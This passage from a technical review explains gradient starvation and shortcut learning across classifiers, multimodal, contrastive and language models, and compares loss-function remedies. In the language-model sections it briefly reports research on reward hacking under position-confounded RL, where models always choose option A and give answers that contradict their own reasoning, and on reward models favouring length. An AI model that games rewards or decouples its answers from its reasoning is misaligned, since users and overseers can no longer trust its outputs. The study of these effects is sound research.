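Most of these results fit together once we account for the reliability of the shortcut and the starting weights. If the shortcut is always right and the network starts from random weights, the error can fade before the hidden layers have learned the core feature, and nothing later in training raises the error again. How much of the core feature the network learns before then depends on how hard that feature is to learn. The probe clearly detected the lower digits in the hidden layers but could not detect the vehicles.

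If some examples contradict the shortcut, the hidden layers keep learning the core feature unless the network memorises those examples. The last layer still gives weight to the shortcut, however. The core feature can therefore be missing from the network at the start of training and present but unused by the end.

In a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer fell gradually as colour became a more reliable predictor of the label. It was 93.8% when colour was 80% reliable, 91.6% at 95%, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. A network trained without any link between colour and label scored 94.5%.

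A pretrained network may already have the core feature in its hidden layers when training on the new dataset begins. Starvation can then keep the network from using or refining the feature, but the network doesn't have to learn it from scratch.

Hermann and Lampinen's XOR test is the main exception. The easy feature predicted the wrong label in a fifth of the examples, yet the network didn't build the harder feature. With only 256 training examples, it may have memorised the ones the easy feature got wrong, as Shah's networks apparently did.

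Later work also found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that no theory yet justifies the method's central assumption, that ordinary training learns both features, and their own theorem concludes that the core feature remains suppressed.

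Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network partly reduces its tendency to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network followed shape in only 21.4% of images. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The hidden layers contained some usable information about shape, but a new last layer could not make shape the dominant feature.

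## Does it happen beyond image classifiers?

The shared error comes from the chain rule, which works the same way for sound, text and robot movements as it does for images, so starvation is possible in many other networks. Showing that starvation happens is harder, because a network can favour one feature for several reasons, and most studies outside image classification record only which feature it favours.

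### Networks with several inputs

Some networks take several kinds of input, known as modalities, such as video with sound or a photograph with a title. Such a network can fit its labels with one modality and neglect the others, just as it can with features. In a common design, each modality has its own encoder (a smaller network that processes that input), and the network adds the encoders' outputs to get its logits. All the encoders learn from the same error.

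Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that a network with two input modalities may learn a class from only one of them. In their set-up, each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. The feature is usually strong enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples it is too weak. Each modality has an encoder with one hidden layer. The output of each hidden unit is proportional to the qth power of the input when the input is small, with q at least 3, and grows linearly when the input is larger.

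Early in training, the errors have hardly changed, and a unit's response g to its feature grows roughly as

dg/dt = A × g^(q - 1),

where A depends on the strength of the feature. Growth of this kind turns a small head start into a large one. Suppose q is 3, A is the same for both modalities, and the responses start at 0.011 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.10. In the two-layer model described earlier, growth was proportional to the current contribution, so the lead would have stayed at 10%.

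In the first phase, one modality comes to dominate while the errors are still large. In the second, the loss starts to fall, and the response to the other modality stays near its starting value until training has almost converged. Starvation can explain only the second phase, because the errors are still large in the first. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same order of events in the XOR task. The random starting weights help determine which modality dominates for each class, so even one with much weaker features has some chance of dominating.

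Under the theorem, the network fits all its training data, but the losing encoder, used alone, is wrong on at least 1/K of new examples, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe this as almost random guessing. With 100 classes, the bound only guarantees an error of at least 1%, while random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. The proof is more informative than the bound, since it shows that the losing encoder hardly learns the feature.

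Adding a modality can therefore make a network less accurate. Suppose the first modality is too weak to classify 1% of examples and the second is too weak to classify 5%. Suppose also that the joint network relies on only the first for 70% of the classes and only the second for the other 30%. Its error is about 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, compared with 1% for a network that uses only the first modality.

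Huang and colleagues also trained a network on about 600,000 products, each with a photograph and a title. They then tested the image encoder and the text encoder separately by training a new linear classifier on each one's output. Both did worse than encoders trained alone, and for some classes the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero. This suggests that the encoders hadn't learned some features, and not just that other features outweighed them in the final sum. It doesn't show that a shrinking error kept the encoders from learning them.

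*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring the mechanism. In its networks, each modality has a branch with its own prediction and loss, but the branches also exchange information, so each prediction can draw on either modality and its error trains both routes. To measure how much a branch relied on the other modality, the researchers replaced the information it received with an average. On videos of hand gestures, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth images, while the depth branch lost only 1% without information from the colour images.

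One hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest. A study of this hypothesis measured speed by summing squared gradients over training, each divided by the squared size of the weights. Across many networks, the imbalance in speed closely followed the imbalance in reliance. When both inputs were identical, the networks favoured neither on average.

In a version of MNIST, each example had a grey digit and a coloured one, and colour predicted the label well in training but poorly in testing. A network trained only on the grey digits scored 99%, while a joint network trained on both scored 45%. Giving extra training steps to whichever modality was lagging raised the joint network's score to 91%.

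This supports the hypothesis about speed, but the evidence for starvation is less complete. A sum of gradients doesn't show whether one modality's signal was weak from the start or shrank because the other modality had already reduced the error. The low score also overstates what the network failed to learn, because the final prediction averages both branches. Even after rebalancing, the grey branch alone scored 99.2%, eight points more than the whole network. On the two realistic datasets, ordinary joint training slightly beat the best single modality, and rebalancing added only 0.4 points for gestures and 1.3 for three-dimensional objects.

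A feature can also compete with a modality that the network has already learned to use. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with one colour for each of ten tasks, so the square alone identified the task. The robot didn't learn to use the square. When the instruction contradicted the square, the robot followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a robot trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of trials.

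Xie and Alanwar attribute this result to modality competition, because the model could already fit the data using the instruction. The result resembles blocking in Kamin's rats. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from the robot's behaviour. They fine-tuned only two versions of the model, one with squares and one without, and the instruction was informative in both. A third version, with squares but no usable instruction, would have shown whether this kind of fine-tuning could teach the model to use the square at all.

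In another of their experiments, one model followed a swapped instruction in 98% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% where the arrangement of objects identified it. The model could follow instructions but did not use that ability in the second kind of scene. A different model, π0.5, followed 28% of swapped instructions in that kind of scene, so the training recipe matters too.

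Some imbalances between modalities don't come from training gradients. *When Language Overrules* (2025) finds that multimodal language models often give text more attention than other inputs, and that repeating the non-text input without adding content makes this worse. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) uses the term "modality competition" for separate training tasks that compete over one shared encoder. Each task has its own error, so doing well on one doesn't remove the learning signal for another.

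### Matching two views without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and has to pick out a copy's partner from the other images in the batch. The usual loss is cross-entropy, with the candidates in place of classes. As Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derive, the push on the partner's embedding is proportional to

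1 - probability given to the true partner.

All the features that could identify the partner share this error. Any feature that remains after the alterations and differs between images can be learned in place of the others, even if it is unrelated to the picture's content.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by attaching a random binary number to each image, the same for both copies. The number is useless for recognising objects but ideal for matching the two copies. The table shows the estimated error that would remain, in a batch of 1,024, if a network used only the number and divided its confidence equally among the images that share it.

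| Random bits | Other images with the same number, on average | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

By this estimate, 15 bits leave almost nothing for the picture to explain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fewer than 15 made the networks ignore the picture completely. But the estimate predicts little harm from 5 bits, whereas Chen and colleagues report that accuracy drops quickly after the first few. They suspect that the part of the loss that pushes different images apart saturates, since each extra bit requires a batch twice as large to have an effect. Such saturation would be close to starvation, but they didn't measure the gradient for the picture's features.

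The random bits barely affected a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input. A likely reason is that the network must reproduce every pixel, and a random number does not help it do that.

Size matters here, as it does in classifiers. Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other, then probed the embeddings for each digit.

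| Width of the larger digit | Accuracy on the small digit | Accuracy on the larger digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5% on the small digit, so the competing digit, at its largest size, had prevented almost all learning about the small one. A network trained with labels stayed at 99% on both digits. But if its labels identified both digits, the network had to learn both to predict them, so this comparison doesn't show that labels prevent starvation.

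Researchers call this effect feature suppression, and it has explanations that don't involve a shrinking error. Robinson and colleagues prove that, with unlimited candidates and evenly spread features, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps a given feature or discards it, so the loss doesn't determine which features the network keeps. They also made the task harder by comparing each image with others that were more like it, which should keep the error large. The networks learned shape and texture better but colour worse. Starvation alone would predict the improvement without the decline, so an embedding apparently also has limited room for features.

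Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute suppression to the solution that training reaches, much as the max-margin account does for classifiers. They prove that, for a linear model, the solution with the smallest weights suppresses features if the embedding is too small or if the alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. When they trained networks with a related method that uses labels, the networks learned to separate subclasses early in training but later lost that ability, which starvation alone doesn't explain.

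A network can also learn the useful feature first and then shift to less useful ones. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) studies networks that match chest X-rays to their written reports. Suppose four reports in a batch describe an X-ray equally well. A network that has learned the medical content gives each a probability of 1/4, which leaves an error of 3/4 on the report actually written for that X-ray. The network can reduce this error further only by using details that single out that pair. As training continued past its best point, this large remaining error shifted the networks' attention from the heart to markers and medical devices. Their accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 to 0.213 while the training loss kept falling.

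### Language models

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. No model can predict every token, so the loss never reaches zero, but a feature can still be starved. Suppose two features always agree and are right 90% of the time. Once the model uses the first feature to predict with 90% confidence, the second gets almost no further training. In every 100 examples, the 90 where the features are right push the second feature's weight up with an error of 0.1 each, and the 10 where they are wrong push it down with an error of 0.9 each. These pushes cancel, so the second feature gets no net gradient even though plenty of error remains.

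The variety of the pretraining text matters more. A cue that predicts the next word in one document fails in another, and the model can learn other features from the errors. Each token also has its own error, so predicting "the" correctly doesn't reduce the error on the noun that follows. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of labelled examples is much closer to training a classifier. Each example may have a single label, one cue may fit nearly all of them, and training can repeat the data until the loss is close to zero. This reasoning is based on the structure of the loss, and experiments on pretraining would have to confirm it.

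Two papers apply the term to language models, but they describe a difference in learning speed without a shared error. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, frequent, easy tokens dominate training at first. Their gradients shrink once the model has learned them, but learning them doesn't reduce the error on the hard tokens. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) attributes the slow learning of meaning to curvature. In its approximation, the gradient in each direction is the curvature times the remaining distance to the minimum, so steep directions dominate the update, but progress in one direction doesn't reduce the gradient in another.

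In preference tuning, different features of an answer share one error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Its loss is two-class cross-entropy, with a margin that measures how much training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Correctness, length and formatting all contribute to that margin.

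Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study a cheap way to make such pairs, in which a large model always writes the "better" answer and a small one the "worse". Any difference in habits then predicts the label. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, that habit alone identifies the "better" answer with an accuracy of

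1/2 + (0.8 - 0.3)/2 = 75%.

A habit can also predict one label in mathematics and the opposite label in coding, so it looks uninformative overall but still works as a shortcut within each subject.

Curci and colleagues tuned a small model, OLMo2-1B, on the same prompts with different pairs of answers. Pairs from many models, ranked by a language model, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 points. The fixed pairs also produced larger margins during training, and therefore smaller errors, as we would expect from starvation. But Curci and colleagues interpret the result as reward hacking, and a misleading habit could do harm even if correctness kept its full gradient. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the same answers and removing only the differences in style.

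Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three tuning methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using data where the spurious correlation was 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and no method was best on every task.

### Does length starve quality?

Developers train language models using scores from a reward model, which usually learns to score answers from pairs that people or other models have ranked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, so a reward model can use length as a proxy for quality. Starvation is plausible here because the model learns both features from the same error on each pair, and fitting a pair by length leaves less error from which to learn quality.

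But length may carry real information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that a spurious correlation doesn't explain the bias well, and favours an account that separates an answer's desirability from how much information it contains. To the extent that people prefer longer answers because they contain more information, an ideal model would use length too, just as an ideal classifier uses colour in Colored MNIST.

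*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to work against length, then retrained the model and tested it on RM-Bench. The hard items in RM-Bench pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and the easy items pair an elaborate correct answer with a plainer wrong one. Accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on the hard items but fell by 41 points to 46.3% on the easy ones. The model seems to have switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones. If length had only been starving quality, weakening its influence should have improved accuracy on both kinds of item. However, the researchers hadn't tuned the strength of the reweighting, and it may have been strong enough to make shortness a shortcut.

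### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and many methods scale each update by how much better the outcome was than expected. This difference acts as the shared error, so an agent that already gets the full reward every time has little left to learn from.

The best-known example of a shortcut outside image classification comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

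Starvation could explain why the agents didn't learn about both the coin and the end of the level, but these experiments don't test it. A simpler explanation is that both goals earned the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if training rarely includes situations where the two goals conflict, an agent can pursue the wrong one and still be close to optimal. The proof is about the training objective and doesn't rely on shrinking gradients.

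In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems where the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, compared with 67% when it was trained on shuffled options.

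The models may still have been able to do the mathematics even when the shortcut determined their final choice. In 66% of the test problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option, according to a language model that judged the reasoning. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, that share fell to under 1%.

The larger Qwen models mostly didn't learn the shortcut. This may be because they were trained with GRPO, which gives no learning signal when all the sampled answers to a question are right. A model that already solves the problems would get no signal to learn the shortcut, so the shortcut would be the starved feature. Mishra and colleagues didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The first stage of training may have mattered more. In that stage, the models had to give a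 letter without any reasoning, and always choosing A is easier than solving the problem in one step.

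## Can a different loss function prevent it?

A loss that penalises large logits can make a network use features that ordinary training neglects. The penalty helps only when the training examples differ in which features they contain or how strongly they contain them. If two features occur in the same proportion in every example, the penalty doesn't change how much the network relies on one relative to the other.

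### Penalising the logits

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues derive spectral decoupling from their theory of the linearised network. Weight decay adds κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the cross-entropy loss. Spectral decoupling replaces this penalty with κ/2 times the sum of the squared logits.

The difference lies in what a response to a feature costs. A strong feature needs only small weights to produce a large response, so weight decay makes it cheap to use. If z_j is the response to feature j and s_j is the feature's strength, the two penalties are

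weight decay: κ/2 × sum over features of z_j²/s_j²,
spectral decoupling: κ/2 × sum over features of z_j².

When two features produce the same response but one is three times as strong, weight decay penalizes the stronger one a ninth as much as the weaker one. Spectral decoupling penalizes both equally, whatever their strengths.

The same cancellation appears in the dual problem, whose unknowns are the remaining errors e_i. With weight decay, gradient ascent on the dual problem changes e_i at a rate proportional to

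log((1 - e_i)/e_i) - (1/κ) × sum over examples k of K_ik × e_k,

where

K_ik = sum over features of u_ij × s_j² × u_kj.

K_ik measures how much example k's error raises example i's margin. When it isn't zero, the two examples interact, which makes the features interact too.

Penalising the logits adds a factor of 1/s_j² to the formula for the best weights. This cancels the s_j² in K_ik and leaves the sum of u_ij × u_kj, which is 1 when i and k are the same example and 0 otherwise. The rate becomes

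log((1 - e_i)/e_i) - e_i/κ,

which involves no other example. Training ends when e_i = κ × margin, and since the equation is the same for every example, every example ends with the same margin. That margin is about 1.63 for κ = 0.1 and 3.36 for κ = 0.01.

In the earlier illustration with two training examples, κ = 0.1 and a second feature of strength 2, the final responses are as follows.

| Strength of feature 1 | Responses with weight decay | Responses with spectral decoupling |
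|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 and 0.53 | 2.29 and 0.33 |
| 6 | 6.23 and 0.36 | 2.29 and 0.33 |
| 8 | 6.96 and 0.28 | 2.29 and 0.33 |

Spectral decoupling doesn't necessarily raise the response to the weaker feature, because it shrinks all the responses. But it keeps the response to feature 1 at seven times the response to feature 2, whereas with weight decay this ratio rises from 7 to about 25.

The derivation describes only where training ends. Before then, gradient descent still learns strong features faster. The cancellation also requires as many features as examples, all with strengths above zero, so that the network can set each example's margin independently.

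### Why a new feature becomes worthwhile

Pezeshki and colleagues also give an informal explanation. Partway through training, a network can reduce its loss on an example by giving more weight to a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option because more weight on the old feature also enlarges the logits of examples that the network already classifies well.

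Suppose two examples have margins of 3 and 0.5. Both contain the known feature, but only the second contains a new one, and all the features have size 1. Under cross-entropy, the push on the known feature is the sum of the two errors, 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43, and the push on the new feature is 0.38. With κ = 0.1, each example's push becomes its error minus 0.1 times its margin, which is -0.25 for the first example and 0.33 for the second. The push on the known feature therefore falls to about 0.07, and the push on the new one falls to 0.33.

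### When every example contains both features

This reasoning fails for the linear model with features of sizes 3 and 1 that always agree with the label. No example contains the weak feature without the strong one, so the penalty cannot favour the weak feature anywhere. The pushes on the two weights are

3 × (error - κ × margin) and 1 × (error - κ × margin).

The penalty changes the bracket, which both weights share, so the strong feature still contributes nine times as much to the margin as the weak one. With κ = 0.1, training stops at a margin of 1.63, of which the weak feature contributes 0.16. Without the penalty, the weak feature's contribution reached 0.50 by time 15.2. The penalised model is therefore less confident than the ordinary one when a new input lacks the strong feature.

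The result changes if the strong feature is a shortcut that is wrong on one training example in a hundred. Using the shortcut then gives the majority and minority groups different margins. Only the core feature can give both groups a margin of 1.63, so the penalised model ends with no weight on the shortcut, while in the ordinary model the shortcut's contribution settles near 2.3. The core feature also overtakes the shortcut sooner in the penalised model, at roughly time 50 instead of 150.

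Differences in size can have the same effect even when both features always predict the label correctly. Suppose the shortcut has size 4 in half of the examples and 2 in the rest, while the core feature always has size 1. Equal margins then require the model to drop the shortcut. But if the core feature varies in size and the shortcut doesn't, the penalised model drops the core feature instead. The penalty leads the model to use whichever feature supports the label most evenly, which may be a mark that looks identical in every picture rather than the animal in the picture.

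### The 2021 results

Pezeshki and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with ordinary training on several of the standard tests.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test set with colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered by an attack | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered by an attack | 14.3% | 24.9% |

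On unaltered CIFAR images, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers chose the penalty's size by averaging accuracy on unaltered and altered images. They used a single attack algorithm, so a stronger attack might remove part of the gain.

On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling did about as well as two methods that compare separate training sets, although it used only the pooled data. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what the penalised network had learned by showing it grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images, and colour without a digit. When given only the reversed colour, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. A network trained by invariant risk minimisation, one of the two other methods, scored 49.6%, which means it ignored colour.

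However, the penalised network was much less certain, with an entropy of 0.41 on these images compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. If the entropy is in natural units, 0.41 corresponds to about 86% confidence, close to colour's true reliability of 85% in training. When the image also contained a digit, the penalised network could use shape to override colour, and its accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network. This matches the desired outcome in the chess-book argument, where a network learns both the arrows and chess.

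The loss itself doesn't explain why the penalised network relied on shape. For any input, the penalty shrinks the best logit towards zero but never changes its sign. A classifier that minimised the expected penalised loss would therefore still classify by colour and score 85% in training, like the ideal classifier described earlier. The penalised network scored only 70.0% in training, so it was probably far from that minimum. Pezeshki and colleagues switched the penalty on after 450 steps, and the result may depend on when training stopped.

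They chose these settings using accuracy in the test environment, as they did for the methods they compared. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in general and that the result shows only that the penalty can influence which features a network uses. They also note that ordinary overfitting began at step 450, so it might be possible to choose that step without the test data.

The CelebA experiment used a variant that penalises the squared distance between the logit and a target, with a separate coefficient and target for each class. It used the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy: coefficients of 0.088 for dark hair and 0.012 for blond, and targets of 0.44 for dark hair and 2.5 for blond.

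If a positive logit means "blond", these targets favour "blond" as well as limiting confidence, because both are positive. For a single image, the loss is lowest at a logit of about -1.5 for dark hair and 4.0 for blond. An image halfway between the two gets a logit of about 1.2, or 77% confidence in "blond". A general shift towards "blond" would raise accuracy on blond men, the worst group, even if the network had learned nothing new about hair. Average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The experiment has no control that makes the same shift without limiting confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from relieving starvation.

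### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues explain the success of such penalties without invoking gradient starvation. A network that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on the majority group than on the minority group. Cross-entropy allows this difference because it keeps falling as the margin on any example grows. A loss that is lowest at some finite margin pushes all the examples towards that margin, which discourages the network from relying on a feature that produces different margins in the two groups.

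They support this with a theorem about the linear task from the section on longer training. That task has a large shortcut, a smaller core feature and many noise inputs. Suppose there are more training examples than inputs, and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b. Then, with probability 1, its weight on the core feature is b and all its other weights are zero.

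In the proof, any weight on the shortcut raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's. To keep all the margins equal, the noise weights would have to cancel that difference exactly on every example. This gives one equation per example, but there are fewer noise weights than examples, and random noise almost never satisfies all the equations. The max-margin solution can combine the shortcut with noise because its margins need not be equal.

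In the paper's experiments on this task, linear models trained with spectral decoupling or similar losses reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data. A linear model trained with the ordinary loss was still below 40% after 50,000. The results for a small neural network differed in a similar way.

The theorem doesn't cover a network with more weights than examples. Such a network can memorise the examples and give them all the same margin, so uniform margins no longer guarantee that it uses the core feature. Puli and colleagues add weight decay when they train large networks, and rely on experiments to show that this is enough.

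The two explanations overlap. When a linearised network can set every margin independently, the dual equation implies that spectral decoupling gives all the examples the same margin. We therefore can't tell from better accuracy whether the penalty worked by separating the features or by evening out the margins. The uniform-margin explanation covers more cases, though, including the linear task, where the 2021 theorem's assumptions fail.

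### A loss that turns back up

Puli and colleagues propose several other losses with a lowest point at a finite margin. One of them, the sigma-damped loss, works as follows:

- Compute the margin m.
- Compute the damping factor 1 - sigmoid(m/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and falls towards zero as the margin grows.
- Multiply the margin by this factor.
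- Put the product into the cross-entropy formula in place of the margin.

For T = 1, the results are:

| Margin | Damped margin | Sigma-damped loss | Ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.73 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The loss falls until the margin reaches 1.278 × T and then rises. In their main text, Puli and colleagues give the best margin as 0.278 × T, which is actually the largest value of the damped margin. Unlike the squared penalty, the damped loss levels off at 0.69, so it does little to reduce very large margins.

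They tested these losses on three standard datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. For the first three columns of results, they chose settings using validation examples labelled by group. For the last three, they used only class labels and chose the settings with the highest accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Loss | CelebA, group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | CivilComments, group labels | CelebA, class labels | Waterbirds, class labels | CivilComments, class labels |
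|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Sigma-damped | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The improvements without group labels matter more in practice, because someone who doesn't know about a shortcut can't label the groups. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples an ordinary network gets wrong, did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments when group labels were unavailable.

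The comparison is still tilted somewhat towards the new losses. They all had separate settings for each class, because the classes are unbalanced, while ordinary cross-entropy had no such adjustment. The cross-entropy baseline also scores lower than the one Idrissi and colleagues reached with a wider search, and their baseline nearly matches spectral decoupling on CelebA and beats it on Waterbirds. CivilComments is the dataset where the new losses keep a clear lead, at almost 70% against 61.3%, but its shortcut hardly reduces the error, so it should cause little starvation.

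On CelebA, a network trained with the sigma-damp loss on equal numbers of examples from each group had 89% accuracy on the worst group, about ten points more than with the usual training data. The loss alone therefore removed only part of the shortcut's effect.

### A strong penalty resembles squared loss

Lim and colleagues doubt that the max-margin tendency is the whole problem. They point out that adding the penalty to squared loss doesn't move the decision boundary. In a linear model, it just divides all the weights by 1 + κ. They conclude that part of the bias comes from learning the labels themselves, because networks trained with squared loss still learn shortcuts. When they trained a small ReLU network with cross-entropy to classify four clusters, the penalty did change the boundary.

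Their argument also implies a limit on what a stronger penalty can achieve. Near a margin of zero, cross-entropy is approximately 0.69 - margin/2. Adding a strong penalty makes the total approximately a squared loss with a target margin of 1/(2κ), so increasing κ further only makes the outputs smaller. Hermann and colleagues used squared loss in the experiments where networks preferred a large shortcut to a more accurate core feature, and a logit penalty does not obviously prevent that preference.

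The best penalty size varies greatly between studies. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), which compared several remedies, used a coefficient of 10 on CelebA and 0.001 on two other datasets. Pezeshki and colleagues had used less than 0.1 on CelebA. If the target logit is zero, a coefficient of 10 keeps the margins near 0.05, where the loss is almost exactly a squared loss.

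### Tests on medical images

*Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2021) tested the penalty on images of prostate tissue and on chest X-rays. The results suggest that it can help a network handle images from a different hospital, but they give little evidence that it overcomes a strong shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers planted a shortcut by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did. The plain penalty did not improve accuracy. The variant with four settings raised it from 75.2% to 83.7%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on images that all had the squares. But the researchers tuned the four settings on the test images, and small changes to them removed much of the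 gain.

As with CelebA, the tuned settings may have worked partly by biasing the networks towards one answer. The loss is lowest at a logit of about -1 for a benign image and 6 for a cancerous one, which pushes the networks to label uncertain images cancerous. The share of cancerous images they detected rose from 52.3% to 71.5%, while the accuracy figures imply that accuracy on benign images fell by about two percentage points. The squares were also too rare to cause much starvation. By the measure used earlier for the standard datasets, they remove only about a tenth of the learning signal for the tissue.

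The plain penalty did better on real differences between images. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on slides from a hospital in Helsinki and tested them on four sets of slides that were progressively less like the training data. Spectral decoupling improved accuracy by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points, with the largest gain on slides from a Dutch hospital. The penalised networks were also less sensitive to blurring and to the strength of one of the two stains. Adjusting the Dutch slides to match the training stains raised the ordinary networks' accuracy by 7.5 points, so differences in staining caused much of their error on those slides. These results are consistent with the penalty making networks rely on more features, but the researchers didn't measure which features the networks used.

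The X-ray experiment was a harder test of shortcut learning. The networks were trained to detect COVID-19, and one version of the training data included over 100,000 extra COVID-negative images, all from a single medical centre in Spain. A network could then identify most negative cases by recognising where the image came from. The researchers measured how well each network ranked positive cases above negative ones on outside data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the Spanish images lowered this score by 0.065 for one training method and 0.067 for the other. Pohjonen and colleagues report that the penalised networks scored higher with both versions of the training data, but they conclude that the penalty did not prevent the shortcut.

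### Whitening the features

Recent work turns the penalty into a step before training. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained on a network's frozen features. Whitening rescales and rotates those features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

For a linear model with centred data, the plain form of spectral decoupling is the same as weight decay on whitened data. This is because the average squared logit, which the method penalises, equals the sum of the squared weights after whitening, up to a constant factor. Whitening makes all directions equally strong, which is consistent with the 2021 derivation, where the penalty removes the advantage of strong directions.

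Holstege and colleagues also extend the theory to data with more noise inputs than examples, which Puli and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. For a similar linear task, they calculate the limit of the whitened max-margin solution as the numbers of noise inputs and examples both grow. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the two features vary only slightly within each class, their formula gives a contribution of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut, whatever the shortcut's size. The classifier therefore relies very little on the shortcut, though it still uses noise to fit what remains.

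On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier by 13.5 percentage points without any group labels. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "not", which often signals a contradiction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be among the high-variance directions that whitening weakens, and that a classifier may need it for the task.

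Whitening can also amplify noise. When there are about as many inputs as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and rescaling them to match the others lets a classifier use them to memorise labels. Standard whitening did badly in this case on the synthetic task, so the researchers adjusted the variance estimates before whitening.

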